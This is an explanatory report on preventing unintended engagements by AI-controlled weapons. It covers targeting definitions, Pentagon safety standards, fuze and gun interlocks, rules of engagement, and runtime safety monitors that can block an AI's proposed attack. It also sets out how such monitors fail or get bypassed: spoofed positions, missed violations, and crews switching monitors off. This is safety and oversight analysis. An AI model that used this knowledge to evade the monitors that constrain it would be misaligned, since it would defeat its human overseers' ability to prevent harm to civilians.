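# Layered Human Oversight and Automated Safety Monitors for AI-Controlled Weapons

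## Autonomous weapons, unintended engagements and the idea of layered oversight

An autonomous weapon can pick out and attack targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 armed forces have deployed such weapons since the early 1980s. Many of the older ones defend ships against missiles. The war in Ukraine has since brought drones with some of the same abilities into daily use over land, where soldiers, civilians and many kinds of vehicles share the roads.

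Armed forces try to prevent mistaken attacks by combining several checks. Most are old: safety engineering, testing, orders about when troops may fire, and a trained person at the controls. A newer one is the safety monitor, separate software that compares an action the AI proposes with fixed limits and can block it. A layer is any check that can stop an attack, whether it is a person, a procedure or a machine.

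### The steps of an engagement

An engagement includes the steps that lead up to an attack as well as the attack itself. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from a Washington think tank, gives the military names for this sequence, "detect-to-engage" or "kill chain". A sensor first detects an object and tracks its movement. A person or machine then determines whether the object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, which soldiers call combat identification. The next step is selection, the choice of that object as the target. The weapon is then fired and guided to the target, either by its own steering or by its operator, and someone assesses the result.

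Machines took over the two ends of this sequence early. In May 1943 an American torpedo, the Mk-24 "Fido", was homing in on German submarines by sound, and from the late 1950s the SAGE air defence network turned radar reports into tracks and showed its operators which defences could reach them. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, first installed on a ship in 1980, automated the steps in between. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx can search, detect, evaluate, track, fire and assess the kill by itself, and it fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) explains that the Navy wanted automated responses faster than human reactions for threats seconds from impact. Horowitz describes the operator's part as turning on the algorithm when more missiles are coming in than people can handle.

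A common type of Ukrainian drone automates much less. In HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian unmanned-systems regiment, describes a function called "target lock". The operator identifies the target on the video feed, selects it and marks it. If Russian jamming then cuts the radio link in the last seconds of flight, the software keeps tracking the marked object and steers the drone to it to complete the attack.

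The number of steps a machine performs is a poor guide to how dangerous these weapons are. CNAS gives the example of CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979 that detected, classified and attacked submarines without human supervision. The risk of a mistaken attack was still very low because the mine ignored surface ships, no civilian objects were at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. A drone that automates only the last kilometre of its flight over a busy road may well be harder to use safely.

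### Where the line of autonomy runs

The most widely cited definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. They distinguish the two by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify potential targets, suggest them to the operator, time the shot and home in on the selected target.

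A "specific target group" is something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not a type of tank. So a drone that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous under the directive, even though a person chose the model. In September 2026, the chair of the United Nations talks on these weapons similarly explained that a system that finds its own targets within a given class still falls under the talks' description of an autonomous weapon.

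The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be difficult to apply to a real drone, such as Ukraine's Hornet, a strike drone with a range of more than 200 km. HuffPost lists the Hornet among the drones with target lock, which would make it semi-autonomous. But George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, says that its AI guidance lets it select its own target once it is over Russian-held territory. Both may be right, since one airframe can have several modes and a software setting can change the mode.

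The definitions are also changing. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a Pentagon push for military AI without agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. In June 2026 the US president ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new text should also cover the software that assigns targets to many drones at once. In September, 128 countries agreed on a common description of lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

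A second distinction is what the operator does during the engagement. In approval mode (often "human in the loop"), the weapon attacks only after the operator approves. In veto mode ("human on the loop"), it attacks unless the operator stops it in time. Phalanx works in veto mode when its algorithm is in control, as do larger air defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes. The directive calls this kind of weapon "operator-supervised", and its design must let the operator intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable.

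Neither approval nor veto covers every case. A pilot who launches a radar-seeking missile approves the attack once, and after that nobody can call the missile back. If the radar turns out to be on a hospital roof, as in Horowitz's example, the pilot approved the attack too early to take that into account. CNAS points out that the directive does not require approval or veto throughout an engagement, though many readers believe it does.

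### Four ways an attack goes wrong

The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when and against whom troops may use force) and the commander's intent allow. CNAS also counts cases of mistaken identity, such as when a crew shoots down an airliner that it believes is a fighter. The crew does, in a sense, intend to hit the object on its screen, but this is surely the sensible reading, since nobody meant to attack an airliner. The definition excludes an unlawful attack that a commander knowingly orders, because the attack hits the target he intended.

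Misidentification of this sort is the first kind of error, and CNAS ranks it as the biggest cause of unintended engagements. It cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan that attributed about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces to misidentification. Human operators made most of those mistakes. The figure shows how much room there is for better identification, but it does not measure how often an AI would err in the same situations.

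An attack can also hit the right kind of target in the wrong place or at the wrong time, for example by striking an enemy launcher across a border or an hour after a ceasefire began. Excessive collateral damage is a separate problem, because too many civilians may be nearby even when the target, place and time are all correct.

The last category is technical malfunction. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a drone that has to fly 200 km on its own and suffers a system error on the way, after which it could endanger friendly troops or civilians. Malfunction overlaps with the other three categories, since a faulty navigation unit can cause an attack in the wrong place. It still deserves its own category because preventing it requires better engineering rather than better judgment by the operator.

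The directive's stated aim is to keep the risk of such events acceptable while the weapon still does its job, not to eliminate them. It expressly rules out minimizing risk "by never engaging targets", so any correct attacks that a layer of oversight stops count against it.

### One engagement, layer by layer

Suppose a brigade is under fire from a mobile rocket launcher hidden near a village. The brigade has a drone whose onboard AI can search a stretch of road, recognise military vehicles and propose one for attack. The drone works in approval mode and carries a safety monitor.

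The first chance to prevent a mistake came years earlier, when engineers checked the design for hazards such as a fuze that arms too early, and testers flew the drone against decoys and jamming. Either group could have held the weapon back from service. Engineers and testers mainly look for malfunctions, though good tests also reveal poor target identification.

Lawyers and senior officials then decided whether the armed forces should have this weapon at all. Their review is meant to catch designs that would misidentify targets or harm civilians too often, even with careful users. This layer has stopped real weapons, including LOCAAS, an American munition that, according to CNAS, could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they judged the risk of unintended engagements too high, especially over larger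 areas or longer flights.

On the day, the brigade commander reads the rules of engagement, looks at the village on the map and hears the staff's estimate of likely civilian harm. The commander can refuse the mission, but in this case restricts it to one stretch of road between 02:00 and 02:40 and prohibits any engagement within 300 metres of a house. These limits address the risks of engaging in the wrong place, engaging at the wrong time and causing collateral damage.

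The operator enters the limits, checks the drone and can decline to launch if something looks faulty. This catches malfunctions and typing errors, such as two swapped digits in a coordinate.

Once the drone is in the air, the AI compares each vehicle with a library of approved targets and proposes a target only if it finds a match. If the brigade's own vehicles carry IFF (identification friend or foe, a radio query that friendly vehicles answer with a coded reply), a reply rules the vehicle out as a target. The lack of a reply is much less conclusive, because an enemy launcher, a farmer's lorry and a friendly truck with a broken radio would all fail to answer.

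The drone now proposes a vehicle as a target, and the operator checks the image. This check covers more than any other layer. The operator might notice that the "launcher" is a crane, or that people are walking beside it, and refuse. How well this works depends on the operator's time and attention, and on resisting automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. In veto mode, the operator would have only seconds to refuse before the drone dives.

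If the operator approves the attack, the safety monitor compares it with its safety parameters, which are limits set in advance. It checks whether the vehicle is inside the permitted stretch of road, whether it is still before 02:40, whether friendly troops are far enough away, and whether the AI's certainty of identification exceeds the set minimum. If any check fails, the monitor blocks the attack. The monitor is strongest against errors of place and time, including those that start with a malfunction. It offers little protection when the AI confidently mistakes a crane for a launcher, because every value is then within its limits. The monitor can also make two kinds of error itself. A false block stops a correct attack, and a missed violation lets through an attack that the monitor should have stopped.

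During the final dive, the operator can still call the drone off if the radio link holds. If the link fails, the drone either breaks off or, with target lock, continues its attack, depending on its design.

Layering is meant to let one check catch a mistake that another misses, because the checks have different weaknesses. Sometimes, however, they share a weakness. If an enemy transmitter shifts the drone's satellite-derived position by two kilometres, the drone's location on the operator's map, the monitor's check of the permitted area and the calculated distance to friendly troops are all wrong at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is the main reason not to judge a system's safety only by its number of layers.

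### The question, and why it is hard to answer

Adding software monitors to established practice will not necessarily reduce unintended engagements compared with using either alone, because the monitors can change how people behave. An operator who trusts the monitor may look less carefully at the picture. A commander may send the weapon on missions that would have seemed too risky without the monitor. Crews may find a way to switch the monitor off if it often wrongly blocks their engagements. Evidence is needed to determine whether the monitor prevents more errors than it causes.

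Good evidence is scarce, partly because unintended engagements are rare. In a hypothetical but not unreasonable case, one engagement in 1,000 is unintended under established practice, and a monitor cuts that to one in 2,000. To meet the usual statistical standard of an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a trial would need roughly 47,000 engagements with the monitor and as many without. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). Even at that pace, the trial would take more than two years, and someone would have to establish what each drone hit.

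No armed force runs such a trial in combat, because a commander who believes that a monitor saves lives will not remove it from half the drones for the sake of a comparison. There is also almost no service record for monitors alone, since hardly anyone would field a weapon with a monitor but no commander or rules of engagement. Comparing units that have monitors with units that do not is unreliable as well. Armed forces may fit monitors first to their most dangerous weapons, which makes the monitors seem less effective than they are, or to their best-trained units, which makes them seem more effective.

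Much of the existing record is secret. The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it, and the newest public edition dates from 2018, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The same report describes a planned shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. If that happens, the "established practice" in the comparison will change before anyone has measured it.

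Drones that fly with little or no data link may leave neither operator logs nor video, which makes it very hard to review an attack afterwards (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Strikes that the monitor correctly blocks are even harder to count than mistaken strikes, which at least leave wreckage and witnesses. Investigators can count a blocked strike only if they recover the drone's log.

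## Conventional weapons-safety practice and the human chain of authorisation

The older checks on the brigade's drone come from shells, naval guns and guided missiles, where engineers mainly worried that a weapon would go off in storage or hit the people who fired it. Commanders and lawyers added checks on what the weapon hits. The United States publishes a good deal about these checks, so the American version is the easiest to examine.

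### Ranking the hazards

Safety work on a new American weapon starts with a list of what could go wrong. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also called MIL-STD-882E, sets the rules for drawing up that list. The standard defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as an event that unintentionally kills or injures people or damages property or the environment. Hazards therefore include both a fuze that can arm in storage and software that can mistake a crane for a rocket launcher.

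Engineers give each hazard a severity and a probability. A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost $10 million or more. It is critical if it could, for example, put three people in hospital. The two milder grades, marginal and negligible, cover lost working days and minor damage. The standard's example scale for probability runs from "frequent", a chance of one in ten or more, down to "improbable", less than one in a million. Each programme chooses its own unit of exposure, such as a launch, a flight hour or the life of one weapon. The choice matters because one mishap per million launches is a very different level of risk from one per million flight hours.

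A matrix converts the two grades into a risk level: high, serious, medium or low. A hazard that could kill never drops below medium, however improbable it is, unless the designers remove it. Nearly every unintended engagement could kill someone and so belongs in the catastrophic column. An official with the right authority must formally accept any remaining risk before the weapon exposes anyone to it. If the risk is serious or high, a representative of the future users must also agree.

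The standard also ranks the remedies by effectiveness. The best is a design without the hazard, like the CAPTOR mine, which did not attack surface ships. The second is a design change that makes the mishap less likely or less severe, the third is an engineered feature that interrupts the mishap as it develops, and the fourth is a warning device. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last. Programmes should avoid relying on this last group alone for any hazard that could kill, and engineers may not record a hazard as eliminated because people have been trained to avoid it.

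In this ranking, a safety monitor that blocks an attack outside the permitted area is an engineered feature. A warning on the operator's screen ranks one step lower, and an instruction to check the image carefully ranks at the bottom. Much of what people call human oversight of weapons therefore belongs to the class of remedy that safety engineers trust least. There is still reason to keep it, since no engineered feature can yet replace a person who notices that a supposed launcher is a crane. But the ranking suggests that instructions to the operator are a poor substitute for a feature that engineers could have built.

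The 2012 text contains little about civilians. The Pentagon amended it in September 2023, and Hales (2023) lists the changes in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. The amendment defined civilian harm and required programmes to consider requirements for reducing it along with their other safety requirements. The Pentagon plan behind the amendment gave three examples of useful features: a way to make a weapon safe, a planned way to call it off after launch, and an adjustable explosive yield. Hales lists no change to the rules on software. The amended text, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), may soon change again. By October 2024 a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering a full revision, according to DeLuca and Vega (2024) in *MIL-STD-882E*.

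### How thoroughly engineers must check the software

Engineers can estimate how often a switch fails by testing thousands of identical switches. Software is different because each program is more or less unique, and a flaw in one copy is in every copy. The Department of Defense says the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. To be cautious, some engineers treat unanalysed software as certain to fail in their calculations.

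The standard therefore replaces probability with the software's degree of control, which is how much it can do before someone or something else can step in. It has five software control categories. The examples here apply them to a gun turret.

| Category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, and nothing can detect an error and step in before the harm | The turret fires faster than anyone or anything could stop it |
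| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or shows a warning on which the operator must act at once | The turret fires by itself, but a separate circuit can cut the firing current |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues a command that a person or another controller must complete, with several independent protections against each hazardous condition | The software aims, a soldier gives the firing command, and backup protections cover each known fault |
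| 4. Influential | Gives the operator safety-related information, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator's response | A display of barrel wear |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | A log of training hours |

"Autonomous" has a different meaning here than in Directive 3000.09, where it depends on who selects the target. A simple timer that releases a bomb with no chance of intervention is category 1 software, even though it does not select a target. A drone that chooses its own targets might be category 2 if an independent mechanism can stop it in time.

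Engineers then combine the category with the severity of the worst mishap the software could cause to get a criticality index from 1 to 5. Software with a lower number needs more checking.

| Category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, detailed design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At index 2 they don't have to analyse the code, and at index 3 they don't have to analyse the detailed design either. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no safety work. An index of 1 means that the software needs the most safety work, not that its design is bad.

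A programme that skips software safety tasks must record the omission as a risk. Missing tasks at index 1 count as a high risk, and the manager must either pay for them or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. This rule is sensible because the least examined software would otherwise look the safest.

### One firing function, rated three ways

An automatic gun turret at the edge of an airbase might have farmland in front of it and a public road to one side. A mistaken shot could kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic whatever else the designers do.

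In the first design, the software detects a person, classifies the person as an attacker and fires within a second. Nothing can intervene to stop it, so the firing function is category 1 with an index of 1 and needs all the analysis and testing on the list.

The second design adds an interlock, a separate circuit with its own sensor that cuts the firing current whenever the barrel points towards the road. This moves the function to category 2, but the index for a function that can kill is still 1, so the first extra layer does not reduce the required checking.

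In the third design, the gun fires only when a soldier gives the command, and several independent protections cover each hazardous condition. This puts the function in category 3 with an index of 2, so the engineers may omit the code analysis. A firing button alone would not be enough, because category 3 also requires the redundant protections. If the worst outcome were an injury of critical severity, the three designs would have indices of 1, 2 and 3, and each added layer would reduce the analysis required.

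An appendix to the standard gives more generous credit for layers, but it is guidance and not a requirement. It grades the risk from a software defect by how many independent interlocks or human actions remain between the defect and a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is high if none remain, serious with one, medium with two and low with three.

A layer of protection lowers the risk rating only for hazards it can guard against. Suppose tests show that the turret's software sometimes mistakes a farmer with a hoe for a man with a rifle. The risk is high in the first design. It is also high in the second, because the interlock only blocks fire towards the road and would not protect a farmer standing in the field. In the third design the soldier can refuse to fire, which reduces the risk to serious, or lower if one of the other protections would also catch this mistake. If a different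 defect swung the barrel towards the road, both the interlock and the soldier could prevent the shot, so the risk would be medium or lower.

The appendix has two weaknesses. It gives a human action the same credit as an interlock, although the main text ranks procedures and training last among the remedies. It also relies heavily on the checks being independent, and a soldier who sees only the software's own picture, with a red box already drawn around the farmer, is not a fully independent check. The appendix does not calculate how far several layers together reduce the failure rate, which is a question for reliability theory.

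Machine learning causes a more basic difficulty, because analysing the code of a trained image recogniser reveals little about its behaviour. That behaviour depends mostly on millions of learned numbers that no engineer can read line by line. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) acknowledges that a function learned from experience may have no specification to check it against, and that no finite amount of testing is sure to reveal every outcome. It predicts that existing analysis methods will become insufficient for autonomous functions. The strictest row of the matrix may therefore require work that engineers cannot fully carry out on the software that most needs it.

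### Safety boards and legal review

A weapon's developers want to see it in service, so the armed services have other people review the safety case. Slides from a 2011 fuze conference of the NDIA, an American defence industry association, name the main boards. The Navy has a Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board with separate panels for fuzes and software, the Army has a Fuze Safety Review Board, and the Air Force has a board for non-nuclear weapons. The developers brief the Army's board, which sends them back with questions until it is satisfied. The board reviews a design before engineering development, before production, and before the Army releases the weapon to troops.

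*Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) explains how this system applies to weapons with AI. Hall, a retired Air Force colonel, was then the autonomy analyst in the Joint Staff's force-structure directorate, and his account predates the changes of 2026. The organisation that wants the weapon must first identify its autonomous functions and decide whether the benefit justifies the risk. Officials then check the planned use against US policy and national and international law. Any munition that a US service could use in a joint operation also needs a joint safety review, which leads to a formal endorsement. The first round of this work should be complete before the weapon enters engineering and manufacturing development, while design changes are still fairly cheap.

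Hall concludes that the process is sound and will need only minor modification as autonomy advances, but his own article gives some reasons for doubt. He writes that operators find it increasingly difficult to predict how an autonomous system will perform against an enemy who adapts, and that machines can be deceived in ways people cannot because machines lack the common sense to recognise faulty data.

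The three performance requirements he would make mandatory are also an odd fit. They cover protecting friendly personnel from hostile action, the system's survival under attack, and its connection to military data networks. A weapon could meet all three and still attack the wrong vehicle one time in ten. The boards' long experience is with explosives that hurt their own side, and it probably applies better to malfunctions than to misidentification.

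Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the many states that have joined it to review whether international law prohibits a new weapon. The United States has not joined, but it has conducted legal reviews of its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. Hall notes that authorised Pentagon lawyers must review each intended weapon purchase. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target.

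The lawyers judge the weapon in its normal intended use, not each future attack. This is fairly easy for a rifle, which does the same thing everywhere. A target recogniser that works well in a desert may do badly in a town, so its lawfulness depends on the conditions of use that the lawyers had in mind. It also depends on the software version, because retraining the recogniser can change its errors even if the drone's hardware stays the same. A review of the old version then covers less than it seems to.

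### Interlocks in fuzes and naval guns

Fuzes are an example of a mature safety layer. A fuze has to keep a shell harmless through years of storage, transport and rough handling, and then make it explode reliably within seconds of firing. American design rules require at least two independent safety features, each released by a different physical effect. In a typical artillery shell, acceleration in the barrel releases the first lock, and spin of thousands of revolutions a minute releases the second. Dropping the shell off a lorry may jolt it sharply, but won't spin it fast enough to release the second lock.

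Under *MIL-STD-1316E*, no single fault may defeat the safety system before or at the start of arming, and the fuze must not be susceptible to common-mode failures, in which several parts fail in the same way. Some such single faults are unavoidable during arming, so designers must confine them to the shortest possible time near the end of the arming delay. The current edition, *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017), defines common-mode failures separately from failures that share a cause.

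*MIL-STD-1316E* allows at most one fuze in a million to arm or go off before someone intentionally starts the arming sequence. From then until the shell leaves the barrel, one in 10,000 may arm too early, but still only one in a million may explode. Between the muzzle and a safe distance, the limit for early arming is one in 1,000. The limits on early arming loosen because the danger lasts for less and less time. A shell may spend twenty years in a depot full of people, but only a few thousandths of a second in the barrel.

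Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a million by testing alone, since even a run of about three million fuzes without a failure would give only 95% confidence. Engineers calculate a fuze's failure rate from those of its parts and test as far as is practical. The calculation is credible because the parts are simple and the two locks respond to different things.

Naval guns have an even simpler interlock. A gun can turn to face its own ship's mast or bridge, and a gunner following a fast target may not notice in time. On a traditional mount, a metal disc cut to match the ship's outline turns with the gun. When the barrel points at part of the ship, the edge of the disc opens a switch in the firing circuit. The gun can keep following its target, but it cannot fire until the barrel is clear, whatever the gunner or the computer orders. Some mounts also have mechanical stops that prevent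 them from turning in those directions at all. The crew has no authority to alter the firing cut-out; the engineers responsible for the gun do that, usually after a refit has changed the shape of the ship.

Newer guns and unmanned vehicles often store their forbidden firing directions as data, which makes the directions easier to update but also easier to get wrong. One example listed by the Department of Defense is an unmanned system that used an incorrect no-fire area and shot into its own structure. Another is a self-defence weapon that opened fire just after a friendly launch and hit the outgoing weapon. A fixed map of the ship could not have prevented the second accident, so the department's guide recommends no-fire zones that change as friendly weapons leave.

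Fuze locks and cut-outs work well because they detect unambiguous physical conditions, such as whether the shell is spinning or whether the barrel points at the mast. No comparable signal distinguishes a military lorry from a civilian one.

### Orders that limit a mission

Once a weapon is in service, its use depends on orders, the broadest of which are the rules of engagement. In US forces, the Secretary of Defense approves a standing set of rules, which always preserves a unit's right to defend itself. Permissions or restrictions are then added for a particular operation. Some of these need the Secretary's approval, while the commander for the region can approve others. The rules typically define which forces are hostile, what counts as a hostile act, and which weapons or targets need permission from a higher headquarters.

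The rules usually require positive identification before an attack. The common American wording is "reasonable certainty" that the object is a legitimate military target, with no numerical threshold. An officer can apply that standard using judgment, but software needs a number. Someone who sets a drone's minimum certainty at 90% has turned a legal judgment into a safety parameter, and the rules offer no guidance on whether 90% is right.

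Air defence crews also operate under a weapons control status, which determines how they handle uncertain cases. Under "weapons hold", a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", it may fire at anything not identified as friendly.

Suppose a radar picks up an aircraft that doesn't answer radio calls, follows no known route and has attacked nobody. The crew must not fire at it under "weapons hold" or "weapons tight", but may do so under "weapons free" on the same evidence. These rules depend on having an "unknown" category, which would be lost if an image recogniser had to label every object friendly or hostile.

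For combat identification, crews check a track against published air routes and consider its speed, height, point of origin, radar emissions and, where possible, appearance. Many forces use a checklist of which combinations of this evidence are enough to call a track hostile, and they reserve the decision for a named officer, who may be far from the launcher.

IFF is one item on that list. An encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend, because a transponder, the radio that answers, cannot easily produce one without the current secret key. Airliners answer only unencrypted civil queries, and anybody could imitate those replies. Crews sometimes switch their transponders off near the enemy to avoid giving away their position, and must switch them back on when they return. The theatre air command publishes the codes and the switching points. The crew has to load the right key on the right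 day, a tedious task that is easy to get wrong.

Other limits restrict where forces may strike. A no-strike list contains objects that the law of war protects, such as hospitals, places of worship and embassies. A separate restricted list contains lawful targets that need special care, for instance a factory that pilots may hit only at night, when the workers are at home. Ground commanders also draw no-fire areas on the map. They can set limits on place and time for a single mission, like the stretch of road and the 40 minutes in the brigade's orders.

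Most of these limits are easier to tighten than to loosen:

| Limit | Who can loosen it | Who can tighten it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | The Secretary of Defense, or a regional commander for some measures | Commanders further down, who must report the restriction upwards |
| Weapons control status | The area air defence commander, or a commander with delegated authority | A subordinate commander, for that commander's own units |
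| No-strike list | The regional command, on evidence that a site has lost its protection | The same command, often after a nomination from another agency |
| No-fire area | The headquarters that set it, one mission at a time; a unit under attack from inside the area may fire back | Any commander, by adding limits for subordinate units |
| Area and time for one mission | The commander who set them, or a superior | The operator, by refusing or breaking off |

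This arrangement is a safety feature because a tired or frightened crew can always do less than its orders allow but cannot authorise itself to do more. Software does not enforce this limit automatically. If the operator's console accepts any value for the permitted area, the operator can widen the area as easily as shrink it. Another problem is that a headquarters can change the weapons control status by radio in a minute, but a drone that has already lost its link will continue under the old status.

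### The 2021 precepts for unmanned systems

The Department of Defense adapted this older practice to unmanned vehicles in a guide containing 36 precepts. The precepts are recommendations, but a programme that departs from one should record its reasons and have the official who accepts the risk approve them. The guide distinguishes the command entity, which is always a human with authority over the vehicle, from the control entity, which operates the vehicle and can be a person or software. In one example, the control entity wrongly requests permission to fire on friendly troops, and the human in command recognises them and refuses.

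Under one of the guide's precepts, weapons should fire only with human consent, or with the consent of the control entity under criteria that the operator has set or verified, such as a place, a time or an event. The control entity may be software, so the human decision can come well before the shot. The guide even allows launching the vehicle to count as authorisation to fire. The precept therefore covers both an operator who studies the target and presses a button and one who launched a drone an hour earlier and has seen nothing since. A companion precept restricts autonomous functions to targets that an authorised human has defined in advance. If a recognition algorithm proposes a person as the target, the operator must make the final decision.

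The technical requirements for firing are stricter and owe a lot to fuze design:

- The weapon should need at least two independent messages in the correct order, each from a separate action by the controller.
- The command to arm and the command to fire should not both originate on the vehicle that launches the weapon.
- Crews should load and power weapons as late as possible.
- AI should not control release racks, rocket igniters or similar parts, and it should have no means of getting around the arming safeguards.

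These rules are slightly at odds with the precept that lets autonomous functions "select and engage" predefined targets. The most natural reading is that AI may find and propose a target, while simpler software with fixed criteria controls the release. The guide leaves that choice to the designers.

Under the guide, a vehicle that loses communications for a preset time should go into a safe state, and the control station should alert the operator. The safe state depends on the situation. An aircraft might fly to a chosen waypoint, and a ground robot might back out along a planned route at reduced speed. As a poor example, the guide describes an unmanned boat whose preset response to a broken steering cable was to circle until it ran out of fuel.

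A weapon that unexpectedly loses contact with its operator should attack only targets that a human has already selected, and that approval should expire after a time that suits the mission. The Ukrainian drones with target lock would probably satisfy both conditions, since the operator marks the target seconds before the link fails. A drone that searches for an hour on an old approval would be less likely to satisfy them.

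For AI functions, the operator should know at every stage whether autonomous behaviour is in use and should be able to switch off learning. According to the guide, testers validate a particular version of the machine's behaviour, so their results no longer apply if the machine goes on learning. Two drones from the same factory could also behave differently after a month in different places. The vehicle may record what it learns, but new behaviour should not affect any safety function until engineers have validated it. Designers can also set a confidence boundary so that the system rejects any prediction outside it and refers the decision to a person.

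Safety software should run separately from the AI, if possible on a different processor. The guide's example is a ground vehicle whose stability checks run separately from its autonomous navigation, so that a bad route cannot roll the vehicle over. Where no operator can supervise an AI function in time, the Department of Defense suggests a "deterministic checkpoint", which in that case is a safety monitor simple enough for engineers to verify, with limits on area, duration and movement.

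## Automated safety monitors and how they block an action

The "deterministic checkpoint" in the Pentagon's 2021 guide is a form of runtime assurance, which engineers already use in aircraft, cars and robots. The machine runs software that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, while a simpler program checks its commands and can overrule them. How much this helps with weapons depends mostly on what the monitor has to check, because a boundary on a map is much easier to enforce than a rule about who counts as a civilian.

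### A controller, a monitor and a fallback

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) divides control of a safety-critical system between two parts. The primary controller performs the task, and can be a neural network, conventional software or a human pilot. Its commands go to an assurance mechanism, which passes on safe commands unchanged and replaces or alters the others.

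In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed in the 1990s, the mechanism switches between the primary controller and a backup. Suppose the brigade's drone is following a lorry towards the edge of its permitted area. One version of Simplex repeats these steps several times a second:

1. The AI proposes a command, for example to keep turning north after the lorry.
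2. The monitor predicts where the drone would be a moment later if it carried out the command.
3. Starting from that position, the monitor simulates a fallback manoeuvre, such as a turn into a circle well inside the area.
4. If the drone could complete the fallback without crossing the edge, the AI's command goes through. Otherwise the drone begins the fallback at once.

The drone therefore always has an escape route that the monitor has checked. Even the program that plans these routes need not be reliable, because if it fails to find a new one, the drone can fly the last one that passed the check.

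Engineers have to verify only the monitor, which is easier than verifying the AI because the monitor doesn't need to do the mission well. They also don't have to repeat the verification whenever someone retrains the AI. This is an advantage for weapons because a limit on where the weapon can be used would still hold after retraining.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance still requires some confidence in the primary controller. It adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for a cyberattack, and they advise against it where a simple controller would do the job. They also ask how to verify the runtime assurance system itself. The usual answer is to keep the switching logic and the fallback simple enough for engineers to prove correct.

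Designers must also choose when the primary controller gets control back. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the danger has passed, while a latched one does so only after a further condition is met. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a latched monitor for a delivery vehicle, which was tried on a model car and a full-size vehicle on a test track. The monitor uses a laser scanner to detect obstacles in a zone around the vehicle, calculated from its speed and steering angle. It also measures the sharpness of the camera image. An obstacle or a blurred image triggers an emergency stop, which only a human safety driver can release.

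### The mathematics of a safe set

A small drone is flying straight towards the edge of its permitted area at 20 metres per second. It can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from the edge, it has not broken any rule yet, but it certainly will. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the machine can keep to the rules indefinitely.

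A function h(x) describes the safe set, where x is the state of the machine, here its position and speed. The state is safe when h(x) ≥ 0. For the drone, a suitable function is

h = 2ad − v²

where a is the strongest braking, d the distance to the edge and v the speed towards it. This is zero or more exactly when the drone can stop in time. At 30 metres it is 300 − 400 = −100, so the drone is outside the safe set although it is still inside the permitted area.

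A monitor that waited for h to reach zero would have to brake abruptly. The control barrier condition avoids this by limiting how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The constant γ sets how early the monitor intervenes. The condition allows h to fall quickly when h is large, more slowly as h approaches zero, and not at all when h is zero. A machine that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition never leaves the set.

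The last piece is a filter that chooses the command. Among all the commands that meet the barrier condition, it picks the one closest to the AI's proposal:

minimise (u − u_AI)², subject to the barrier condition

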